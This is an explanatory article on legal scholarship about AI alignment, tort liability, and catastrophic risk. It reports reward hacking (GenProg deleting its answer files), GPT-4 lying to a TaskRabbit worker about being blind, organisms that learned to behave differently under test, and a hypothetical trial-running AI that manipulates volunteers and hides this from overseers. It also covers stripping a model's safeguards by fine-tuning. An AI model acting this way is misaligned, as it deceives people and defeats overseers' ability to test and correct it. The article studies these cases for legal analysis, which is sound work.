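# Legal scholarship on AI alignment and catastrophic risk from misaligned AI

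## What is the alignment problem, and which legal terms does it call for?

The alignment problem is the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. Computer scientists have written the most about it, but it also concerns lawyers, because a system that pursues the wrong goal can injure people who never agreed to its use, and someone has to decide who should have prevented the injury and who pays for it. Some legal scholars also discuss the argument that highly capable systems could one day cause a global catastrophe.

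A harmless case from software engineering illustrates much of the difficulty. In 2009 four computer scientists introduced GenProg, a program that repairs faults in other programs. It works by variation and selection, as Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. GenProg makes many variants of the faulty code by copying, deleting and reordering parts of it, runs each variant against a set of tests, and makes further variants from the ones that score best. The search succeeds when a variant passes every test.

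In one experiment, a test scored programs repaired by GenProg, an automated repair tool, by comparing their output with a file of correct answers. Weimer, one of GenProg's makers, reported in a 2013 keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, that the resulting repair was to delete the file and output nothing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes what the researchers saw. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One variant had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to that variant and all its peers.

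A random change happened to delete something, and the scoring rule rewarded it, so the repair required no ill will or understanding. Other repairs happened the same way. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. GenProg also repaired a web server with a security hole in POST, the function through which visitors send data to a site, by removing the function.

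Arbel, Tokson and Lin retell these cases for lawyers, a little loosely, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 law review article. They say the web server lost all communication, but Weimer reports only the loss of POST. They also call GenProg extremely effective at its own goals, as opposed to the researchers', though "effective" here can only mean good at passing tests. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) cites a check that found almost all the repairs by GenProg and two similar tools to be incorrect. Repairs are now usually judged by whether they match the fix a human developer wrote, which GenProg's makers consider probably too strict. But they accept that tests describe only part of what people want from a program. Some program will always satisfy that partial description without doing everything people want.

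### Aligned with whom?

Arbel and colleagues define the alignment problem as how to make sure that AI systems pursue their goals efficiently while respecting human social values. In a footnote, they ask whose values those are, since shareholders, workers, the nation, people now living and even animals have competing claims.

A system can match its developer's intent, its user's wishes, or the interests of society, including people who neither built the system nor use it. GenProg failed to match its developers' intent when it deleted the file. A user's wishes may also differ from the developer's. For example, a customer may want an answer that the developer trained a chatbot to refuse.

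Suppose a delivery company buys a route-planning system that shortens journeys by sending vans past a primary school when children are arriving. The system makes deliveries faster, as its developer and the company wanted, but it endangers the children. It is aligned with its developer and its user but misaligned with society. Arbel and colleagues are chiefly concerned with this social misalignment, where the harms are spread broadly. "Misaligned AI" covers any system that pursues goals its developers, its users or society did not want, so the term's meaning depends on which of them the writer has in mind.

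### How a system comes to pursue the wrong goal

Three ideas from the technical literature recur in legal writing. One is goal specification, the task of stating a goal that captures what people really want from a system. Arbel and colleagues give the example of an Oxford computer scientist who designed a system to prevent crashes between two trains on partly shared tracks. The system kept the trains from moving at all, because nobody had specified that they should also reach their destinations. People also meet targets in ways that defeat the target's purpose, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. When Wells Fargo rewarded employees for the number of accounts that customers opened, employees created millions of fake accounts. Lawyers will recognise a similar problem in the difficulty of writing a complete contract.

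More careful drafting largely solved this problem for GenProg. A sixth test for the web server produced a high-quality repair, and Lehman and colleagues report that better scoring rules, or a ban on certain behaviour, eventually fixed all the GenProg failures they describe. Arbel and colleagues think careful drafting is a false hope for stronger systems, because a more capable and autonomous system has more ways to reach its stated goal, including more that nobody intended. Another difference is that GenProg's researchers could inspect the programs, see what had happened and run the search again, and no one had been hurt in the meantime.

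The second idea, instrumental convergence, is the thesis that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Staying in operation, controlling the surroundings and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, and deception often is too. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers enabled the language model GPT-4 to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it was a person with impaired vision, and the worker solved the puzzle. Few details were published, and Arbel and colleagues advise treating the story with some skepticism. They also found relatively little evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time. They left open whether those models were not capable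 enough to show the tendency or the tendency is weaker than the thesis implies.

Concealment also arose in an older experiment that involved no language. Lehman and colleagues describe how a researcher named Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he moved each new mutant into a separate test environment and eliminated it if it outpaced its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs, and the organisms evolved to perform the rate-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them escaped elimination. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. Because the experiment involved tiny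 programs under selection, it provides little evidence of how often a modern AI model would behave differently under test. But it does show why a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks, which matters for any law that relies on testing before release.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's capability and its ultimate goals are independent of each other. His example is a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. If the thesis is right, a system clever enough to understand ethics would not necessarily act ethically. It could understand that people object to its conduct and have no goal to which the objection matters. The thesis is a claim about what is possible and does not address how often training would produce such a system.

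### Catastrophe and misuse

Arbel and colleagues see two broad routes from misaligned AI to very large harm. A system might cause mass harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal, or it might try to take control of the environment and resources that people depend on. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital institutions. Existential risk is the narrower and worse risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An accident that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would still control its future. If people permanently lost the ability to overrule their machines, that would be existential even if everyone survived. Legal scholars disagree about how likely either outcome is.

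Misuse differs from misalignment, though the two often appear together. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and the system helps. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants asked a language model made by Meta how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but after the researchers spent roughly $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues note that getting the instructions is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment does show how easily developers lose control of a model, as they argue, but it is an example of misuse because the altered model did what its user asked.

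*Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 magazine essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives an example of misuse and one of misalignment. Someone who gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam has misused it. In the second example, a drug company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a drug that can have extreme side effects. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part without reporting the difficulty to its human overseers, and some of them fall badly ill. This is misalignment because neither the company nor the developer wanted that. The distinction is less clear when an owner discovers what a system is doing and lets it continue, as the delivery company with the vans would then begin to look like a misuser.

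The difference matters in practice to a court because a person behind the scam meant to cheat, whereas no human chose the deceit that harmed people in the clinical trial.

### The legal terms

In his talk, Weimer described a GenProg experiment in which two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, so a program that always crashed counted as having passed. He asked his audience to imagine this happening at a company and to say whose "fault" or "responsibility" it was, which is also the question a lawyer would ask. One could blame whoever wrote the tests, the makers of the repair tool, or the company that installed the repair without checking it.

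Tort law deals with questions of this kind when someone gets hurt. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person (the plaintiff) can sue the person responsible (the defendant), usually for money. Much of the debate about AI concerns two forms of tort liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm even if the defendant took reasonable care.

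Blasting with dynamite, one of Weil's examples, shows the difference between negligence and strict liability. A contractor blasts rock near a road. She uses the right charge, covers the rock with heavy mats, posts guards and sounds a warning, but a stone still flies out and breaks a passer-by's arm. Under negligence, the passer-by loses because he can't prove that the contractor left out a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, he needs to show only that the blasting caused the injury and that flying rock is the sort of foreseeable harm that makes blasting dangerous, so he wins. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon activities that create large risks for others even when people carry them out with care. Keeping a tiger also brings strict liability. But if the contractor's truck backs over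 someone's foot, ordinary negligence applies, because reversing trucks are not what makes blasting dangerous.

The choice of rule determines who pays for the arm, and it can also affect whether the contractor blasts at all. Weil points out that courts in negligence cases ask how carefully the defendant did something and rarely whether she should have done it. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Suppose that blasting saves the contractor $20,000 compared with digging by machine, and that after every reasonable precaution a 1 in 100 chance remains of an injury that costs $3 million. The expected harm is $30,000, which is more than the saving. Under negligence the careful contractor pays none of it, so she blasts. Under strict liability she can expect to pay $30,000 to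 save $20,000, so she digs by machine instead.

The $30,000 that falls on other people under negligence is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated for it. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the way they treat blasting, so that developers bear such costs. This comparison is disputed.

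A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for losses such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain. These are meant to put the plaintiff where they would have been without the injury. A court may add punitive damages to punish or deter, but American courts ordinarily reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct.

All of this happens ex post, after the harm, whereas ex ante rules apply before it. A town regulates explosives ex ante when it requires a licence to handle them, inspects the site or bans blasting near schools. The AI equivalents are licences for developers, compulsory tests before release and outright bans. Most legal systems use both kinds of rule for dangerous activities, and Arbel and colleagues want both for AI. Ex post rules need a survivor to sue and a court to hear the case. This limit matters especially for AI because, as Weil points out, nobody could bring a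 lawsuit over human extinction.

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights or bear legal duties in one's own name. Human beings have it, and so do corporations, which can own property, sign contracts and be defendants. A tiger does not, so a person it injures sues its owner. The law ordinarily treats AI systems the same way, so claims over harm they cause are brought against the person or company responsible for them.

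## How did legal scholars come to write about misaligned AI?

Lawyers came to write about misaligned AI from two directions. A few were writing about global catastrophe in general and included AI among the dangers. Others were writing about particular machines, such as driverless cars, and asked who should pay when one hurt somebody. Several legal writers had already described the problem by 2023, when a workshop in San Francisco brought lawyers and AI safety specialists together to plan a field of study.

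### Early works, 2004 to 2016

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Parson's review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), counts four main risks, including asteroid impacts and a runaway chain reaction. AI is not one of the four, but Posner discusses it under scientific accidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong, collects the passages in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*. Posner thought robots smarter than humans might be only decades away, and that people might then become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". He also saw that a robot could be destructive without being conscious.

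Posner seems to have known almost none of the earlier technical writing on the subject. He worried that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work dominates the later debate, expected the danger to come from instrumental convergence, which requires no rebellion. A regulator who accepted Posner's account would watch for machines that start to question their orders, but on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account a machine that never questions them can be just as dangerous.

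In his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner wrote that scientists could not be left to decide on protective measures by themselves, but that law, his own profession, was "making little contribution". He suggested that lawyers might be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating the harm a vigorous response to terrorism would do to civil liberties.

Posner thought that slowing technology down might be the right response to scientific accidents. In *Accelerating AI*, an essay for the online companion to the *Northwestern University Law Review*, McGinnis (2010) rejected slowing AI down. He argued that rival states would gain a military advantage by continuing, and that no government could easily stop individuals from doing the research. He wanted the United States to fund "friendly AI" instead, which he defined as AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom "through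 either malevolence or stupidity". He called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown because people who held it assumed that machines would share human malice. This is a fair answer to Posner's worry about rebellious robots, but it does less to address the other worry, since the GenProg program that deleted its answer file had no malice either.

McGinnis wrote in a footnote that AI had "not bulked large in legal scholarship", and cited only Lawrence Solum's 1992 article there, on whether an AI system could serve as a trustee.

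Wilson's *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (2013) proposed a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with a body of experts, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publication. He regarded only bioengineering as an immediate threat. The later risks he listed from AI included programming errors and "benevolent" goals that turn out to conflict with human interests. The article was the first publication of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research organisation. According to GCRI's staff page, *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, few people in law are drawn to such risks.

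Wilson expected little from the courts, and he cited the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some opponents feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They asked courts in several countries, and the European Court of Human Rights, to stop it, but every attempt failed. An American appeals court held that one plaintiff had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The collider has since run without harm, but Wilson argued that courts are badly placed to weigh a minority scientific opinion about an untried technology.

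Scherer (2016), a practising attorney, wrote the early article that reads most like the current literature, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It distinguished two ways of losing control of a machine. Local control is lost when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and general control is lost when no human can. If a delivery drone stops obeying its owner but the police can still ground it, only local control is lost. Scherer pointed out that even a general loss of control need not endanger the public, provided the system's objectives align with the public's. He thought this alignment would be hard to secure because human values are nearly impossible to define precisely.

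Scherer took his illustration from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI. In the example, programmers tell a system to minimise human suffering, but people always find some way to suffer, so the system's surest solution is to eliminate all people. Scherer wrote that if such systems proved more than a theoretical possibility, the law would have to act before they caused harm.

He also explained that this would be difficult because a nuclear plant is expensive and visible, whereas someone can write AI code in a dorm room, with collaborators in other countries whom they have never met. But Scherer noticed that large companies were already buying AI developers (Google had paid $500 million for the British developer DeepMind in 2014), which would give regulators identifiable companies to oversee. He proposed an agency to certify AI systems. Makers and operators would face limited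 liability for certified systems and strict liability for uncertified ones.

These writers drew on largely the same technical sources. McGinnis and Wilson both cite the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Scherer cites MIRI's research agenda and thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who had written on friendly AI with Bostrom. Because they did not reach their conclusions independently, their agreement is weak evidence of the danger. Posner is the partial exception, since he had read little of this material.

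### Future generations and the Institute for Law & AI

Another route into the subject was longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well deserves particular attention. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar, worked with the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that wanted legal scholars to choose their questions by importance. He told the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that scholars should be explicit about how they set their priorities, and that his own group concentrated on protecting future generations.

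Winter and Eric Martínez surveyed legal academics to find out whether they shared it. According to Harris's *Paper summary*, the sample was 516 legal experts at leading English-speaking universities in common-law countries, whose law descends from England's. Martínez and Winter describe the findings in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects various groups and how much it should. For people in the far future, the desired rating was roughly two and a half to three times the current one, and about as high as the protection respondents thought people alive today already receive.

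In the same survey, 74.5% of respondents agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the future at least 100 years from now. For at least 1,000 years from now, 40.9% agreed, still more than the share who disagreed. Answers were similar for risks from AI in particular. A separate survey of over 1,000 American adults found the same wish for more protection.

Martínez and Winter's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that legal longtermism is common sense, and even "a democratic mandate". Respondents could give future people a high score without taking anything away from anyone else, but legislatures have to make that trade-off. The survey measures goodwill towards future generations and confidence that law can influence risks from AI. A professor could have both without thinking that a catastrophe is likely, and could even consider misaligned AI a minor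 problem.

The Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), and its subject changed along with its name. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) is in the old project's series but lists Martínez and Winter under the new institute's name. In November 2023 the institute published *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a long literature review that describes a community of researchers that had "come into its own" by analysing the problems of advanced AI and proposing policies for it.

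### The 2023 workshop and its agenda

In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) report three propositions the group agreed on.

The first was that AI could profoundly affect human life, the economy and society, though participants disagreed about how much and how soon. The second was that advanced systems could cause large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", and that without adequate regulation the danger would grow as they became more capable. The third was that lawyers had a distinctive part to play in reducing the risk. The group argued that lawyers already know the alignment problem as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting one party to act in the interest of another who cannot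 fully observe or direct it. Lawyers are also used to writing rules for complex systems that nobody can fully predict.

None of the three propositions mentions extinction, and most of the dangers listed under the second, such as bioterrorism and mass surveillance, involve people misusing AI. Arbel and colleagues mention misaligned systems later, when they define the field of AI safety. The moderate wording probably made agreement easier. The people who agreed had also chosen to attend a meeting on AI risk at an AI safety organisation, so their agreement is weak evidence of what law professors in general believe.

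Eight of the participants published the resulting agenda in March 2024 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. It opens with ten background questions, including whether regulators should concentrate on research, on the companies that build models or on particular uses, and how anyone could audit an inscrutable and possibly deceitful system. The remaining 54 questions fall under 11 fields.

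| Field | Questions | One of them, in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| International law | 6 | Could agreements among many countries slow an AI race? |
| National security and military law | 8 | When does an AI system's action on foreign territory amount to an act of war? |
| Constitutional and administrative law | 9 | If the government shuts down a dangerous model in an emergency, has it taken private property? |
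| Antitrust law | 3 | Would competing developers break the law by agreeing to pause? |
| Private law | 6 | Who is liable when an AI system with no human user causes harm? |
| Criminal law and procedure | 4 | How far may the government investigate a laboratory it suspects of dangerous work? |
| Tax law | 5 | What taxes would produce a desirable pace of development? |
| Environmental law | 2 | How should liability work when an autonomous system damages the environment? |
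| Political economy | 4 | How far can the public trust self-regulation? |
| Intellectual property law | 3 | How much trade secret protection should AI laboratories have? |
| Corporate law and financial regulation | 4 | How does limited liability affect the use of dangerous systems? |

The longest list of questions, on constitutional and administrative law, is mostly about American doctrines and would be of little use to lawyers in other countries. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the questions reflect a small group at a single meeting.

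They also announced a new organisation, the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), where scholars could discuss draft papers. The agenda names no funder for CLAIR. The Center for AI Safety offered computing power and other technical help to legal scholars who needed it. The eight authors worked at eight law schools, seven in the United States and one in Israel.

### Was legal scholarship really silent?

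In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2024, Arbel and colleagues wrote that legal scholarship had "offered little" to the debate on regulating AI as a technology. They said computer scientists, technologists and companies dominated that debate, even as Congress held hearings and the White House issued an executive order. They named two notable exceptions: Noam Kolt's "Algorithmic Black Swans", on preparing for rare and very large harms, and Simon Chesterman's "From Ethics to Law", on why, when and how to regulate AI. They described their own article as among the first legal scholarship on the alignment problem.

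They acknowledged the large literature on specific uses of AI, which covers topics such as copyright disputes and car accidents. They also praised broader work, including Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), which examined how American and European lawmakers had converged on risk regulation. But they thought most such work still concerned how people use AI and left open whether to regulate its development.

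The list of exceptions is still too short, because Scherer had proposed an agency for AI as a technology eight years earlier, and Wilson had proposed a treaty before that. Scherer also wrote about aligning a system's objectives with the public's. The claim by Arbel and colleagues to be "among the first" on alignment is true if "among" is read loosely, and they did cover the subject in much more depth. Scherer spends about three pages on control and Wilson about two on all the risks of AI, whereas *Systemic Regulation* devotes one of its four main parts to the alignment problem.

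McGinnis complained of silence on the subject in 2010, and Scherer wrote in 2016 of "radio silence" from legal scholars, though Scherer did cite McGinnis and Posner. Articles on the subject existed before 2023, but scholars rarely responded to one another's work.

### From 2024 to 2026

That began to change quickly. Arbel, posting on the web forum LessWrong as yonathan_arbel, recommended eight works to someone planning a course on AI safety. He listed the agenda, *Systemic Regulation* and Kolt's article, which appeared in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024. He also listed Gabriel Weil on tort law and catastrophic risk, and a work he wrote with Mirit Eyal on tax incentives for safety. Two more works were by Peter Salib, one on why the constitutional protection of free speech does not cover AI outputs and one, with Simon Goldstein, on giving AI systems rights to make people safer.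 The last was "Law-Following AI", by Cullen O'Keefe and others, about designing AI agents to obey human laws.

Several of these papers take up questions from the agenda, including tax, free speech and liability. They also came from a small group of scholars. Six of the eight works share at least one author with the agenda, which had eight authors, and Arbel, who apologised for including himself, wrote or co-wrote three. Another scholar's list would no doubt look different.

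LawAI had organised part of its research into two programmes, one on AI agents and the rule of law and the other on international regulatory institutions. In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) raised further questions for research. One was how to regulate models that a company uses internally before release, since most existing proposals apply only once outsiders can use a system. Another was who would check a government that built frontier AI itself.

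O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether officials can monitor AI development, a problem that Scherer thought the market was solving. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a number of writers proposed requiring approval for any model trained with very large amounts of computing power. The plan relied on this training taking place in a few big data centres that officials could watch. O'Keefe and colleagues report that newer methods, including training spread across many sites, have cast serious doubt on the plan. They do not reject licensing, because people generally obey the rules on driving and hunting licences even though the state cannot watch every driver or hunter.

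More recent work draws on actual disputes. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* starts from a lawsuit between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The paper warns that Congress can achieve only a limited amount by writing rules in advance, because each government AI system involves a great many separate choices.

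LawAI has also started a joint project on the EU's AI Act with a programme at the University of Cambridge. LawAI and the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, a Washington think tank, arranged a discussion of recent cases in which developers failed to contain their AI agents.

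## Is alignment a problem that law already knows?

The lawyers at the 2023 workshop recognised the alignment problem because they already knew the principal-agent problem. When a homeowner hires a roofer, she is the principal and he is her agent. She wants a roof that will last thirty years, but he wants to finish early and get paid, and she can't see how many nails he used. Economists call her losses "agency costs", which include what she spends on checking his work as well as the damage from leaks. Lawyers have dealt with careless and disloyal agents for centuries, so if an AI system is another such agent, they have many remedies to offer. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) accepts most of this analysis but doubts that the usual remedies will work.

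### A reward function as an incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and law and economics professor Hadfield develop the comparison in detail. They begin with the contract that a principal would write in an ideal world. It would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and a court or some other body would enforce it. Under such a contract, the agent would do best for himself by doing exactly what the principal wants.

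A reward function has the same role in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that score well. The function assigns a number to every combination of situation and action. Designers want those numbers to be right everywhere, but they can only check the situations they have thought of. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system collected points by circling the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

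Real contracts fall short of the ideal because people can't foresee everything, working out clauses for unlikely events costs money, and a clause is of little use if no court could check whether anyone had kept it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each reason in AI design: designers overlook side effects, have limited time, and want some things that no known training method can produce. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. In their example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

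Other gaps are deliberate. Two companies may expect to know more next year and plan to renegotiate then, or they may prefer to leave a question to a judge. A designer who releases a system now and plans to correct its reward later makes a similar choice, though strangers may bear the risk in the meantime. People also leave gaps to gain an advantage, as when a seller who knows the cellar is damp doesn't propose a clause about it. The analogy is weaker here, because designers don't bargain with their systems. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a very capable system might withhold information that it predicted people would use to change its reward.

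They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Better tests eventually fixed GenProg's failures, but the researchers fixed each failure only after they had seen it, much as a landlord adds a clause about pets after a tenant brings one home. GenProg is therefore not a counterexample to the claim, which is that no one ever finishes specifying what they want.

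A machine seems easier to align in one respect, because a designer chooses its goal, whereas the roofer arrives with interests of his own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this but argue that a conflict of interest still appears as soon as the stated reward departs from what people value, because the system then pursues the reward at their expense.

### Where the reward and the value part

In the simplest formal version, R is the reward that the designer states and V is what the principal values. The agent takes the action with the highest R, but the principal would have chosen the action with the highest V. Her loss is the difference in V between those two actions. She loses nothing if the same action ranks highest on both, even if R and V otherwise differ.

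Suppose a homeowner has a painting machine and gives it one point for every square metre it turns white. Her house has 200 square metres of wall and 30 of window. She also values each painted square metre of wall at one point, but she would lose 80 points if she had to remove paint from the windows.

| What the machine does | R | V |
|---|---|---|
| Paints half the walls | 100 | 100 |
| Paints all the walls and no windows | 200 | 200 |
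| Paints all the walls and all the windows | 230 | 120 |

The machine paints the windows, and she loses 80. Yet R and V agree perfectly on the first two options. A cheaper machine whose paint wouldn't stick to glass could choose only between those two, so it would pass every test and look aligned. Real systems can show the same pattern. Kolt cites Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who found that more capable agents often scored higher on the stated reward and lower on the true one than less capable agents.

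Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how bad the loss can get. In their model, the principal values L different things, the reward covers only J of them, and resources are limited. They identify the conditions under which an agent that raises the reward indefinitely will lower the principal's total utility without limit. The agent can take resources for the J things from the others. If the painting machine were rewarded for ever whiter walls and had access to its owner's bank account, it could spend the grocery money on more coats of paint.

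This result is about a model, and a real machine would eventually run out of paint or money. But it explains why leaving something out of a goal can be worse than giving it slightly too little weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can do better if she can revise the reward over time, which is an argument for keeping the power to interrupt.

Economists had already found a related problem with human pay. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary may work better for this reason. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. A quick arrival is easier to reward than consideration for other drivers, so a designer may get a better car by rewarding speed less than she could. This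 is probably the analogy's most practical advice, and it isn't obvious, because engineers tend to improve whatever they can measure.

### Why a human painter leaves the windows alone

A human painter paid by the square metre would not paint the windows, even if nobody had mentioned them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not cover vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase.

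She does so because her contract includes more than its written terms. A court would read into it a duty to take care of the customer's property, so she might have to pay for the vase. She might also lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Her employer knows this when he hires her, so he can risk a short contract. The unwritten terms protect her too, since nobody could expect her to finish the job if he locked her out.

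Arbel and colleagues use the instruction "paint the house white" to show how much a short sentence leaves out. The first column below gives terms from their list, slightly reworded. The other two columns show where a human painter gets each term and what a machine would need instead.

| Unstated term | Why a human painter keeps to it | What a system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the walls, not the windows or the floor | Everyone in the trade knows what the job covers | A list of surfaces, or a good grasp of what people mean by the job |
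| Leave the house intact | She would have to pay for damage | A cost for every kind of damage, including kinds nobody listed |
| Do not paint the cat | It would never occur to her | A cost for harm to animals |
| Use non-toxic paint | Safety rules apply, and she breathes the fumes herself | A cost for an injury that the system can't suffer |
| Pay helpers at least the minimum wage | The law requires it | A limit that the customer can't remove |
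| Do not manipulate people into doing the work | She could face a fraud claim and lose her good name | A limit on methods as well as results |

The painter can also ask the customer. She would check which shade of white the customer had in mind, and if she found rotten wood under the old paint, she would probably stop and call. Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, expects much the same. Kolt explains that an agent must make a reasonable inference about what the principal wants and sometimes has to ask. But asking takes up the customer's time, and a painter who calls every ten minutes saves the customer very little trouble.

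The minimum wage differs from the other terms because it binds customers whatever their contract with the painter provides. Most customers would agree to the rule about the cat if asked, but some would rather pay helpers less than the law allows. A system that filled every gap by working out what its customer wanted would therefore follow the rule about the cat but could still underpay the helpers.

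Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions. They think writing all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer depends too much on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will mind about the vase, unless it is sacred to those same patients.

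Those are two separate abilities, and progress on the first has been more visible. In 2000 the law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote that computers don't know when you meant 100 but typed 1000. Kolt remarks that powerful language models call this into question. A model that can hold a conversation about house painting can presumably work out that the customer wants to see through her windows. But a system could predict disapproval accurately and give it no weight, as the orthogonality thesis allows. It could also learn to avoid disapproval by hiding the broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the second ability to guilt, which can trouble people even when nobody is watching. They present their proposal as a conjecture and a research programme, and report no experiment that tests it.

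### The corporation as a misaligned agent

A corporation is also an artificial creation with a stated goal. Arbel and colleagues point out that founders and corporate law set that goal, most often as maximising shareholder value, and that many firms break the law to reach it. They give Enron and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as examples, and Wells Fargo's fake accounts as a case of a badly chosen target. The misalignment harmed different people in each of the three cases.

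Enron, an American energy company, hid its debts and overstated its profits until it went bankrupt in 2001. Its shareholders, whose wealth the company was supposed to maximise, lost their money. This was an ordinary principal-agent problem between managers and owners. At Wells Fargo, the managers were the principals, and their employees opened the fake accounts without the customers' permission. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

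In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil from BP's well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The disaster fits social misalignment well, because fishermen along the coast had no contract with BP and no say in how it drilled. But it's a poor example of profitable lawbreaking, because the spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars. It looks more like a side effect of pursuing a goal that gave safety too little weight.

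These cases show that a powerful agent with a simple goal can do great harm under a mature legal system. They are less useful as a guide to controlling AI, because a corporation acts only through people. An employee can refuse an order or call a journalist, and executives can be sent to prison, as several from Enron were. Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to be harder to align than firms because AI systems lack human motives.

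Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, as a case in which a corporation's human side mattered. Google had many reasons to care about the error, including the ethics of its staff and the reactions of users, advertisers and investors. The software's reward included none of these reasons.

Their suggested remedy comes from economics, where one answer to a principal-agent problem is to sell the firm to the agent, so that he bears the results of his own decisions. For an AI system, this would mean a reward that includes the wider effects of its work, such as bad publicity or the loss of users. That might well have helped with the photographs. But the corporate cases show the remedy's limit, because a system aligned with all of BP's interests would have counted harm to the fishermen only as far as BP expected to pay for it.

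### What the usual remedies assume

Kolt writes about AI agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. In an example he borrows from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which goods to sell, how to market them or which customers to leave alone. The agent will probably know more than the user about what it is doing, and it may hand parts of the job to other agents. The user also can't take its loyalty for granted, because a company with its own commercial interests built it. Lawyers have met all of these problems with human agents and have three main ways of dealing with them.

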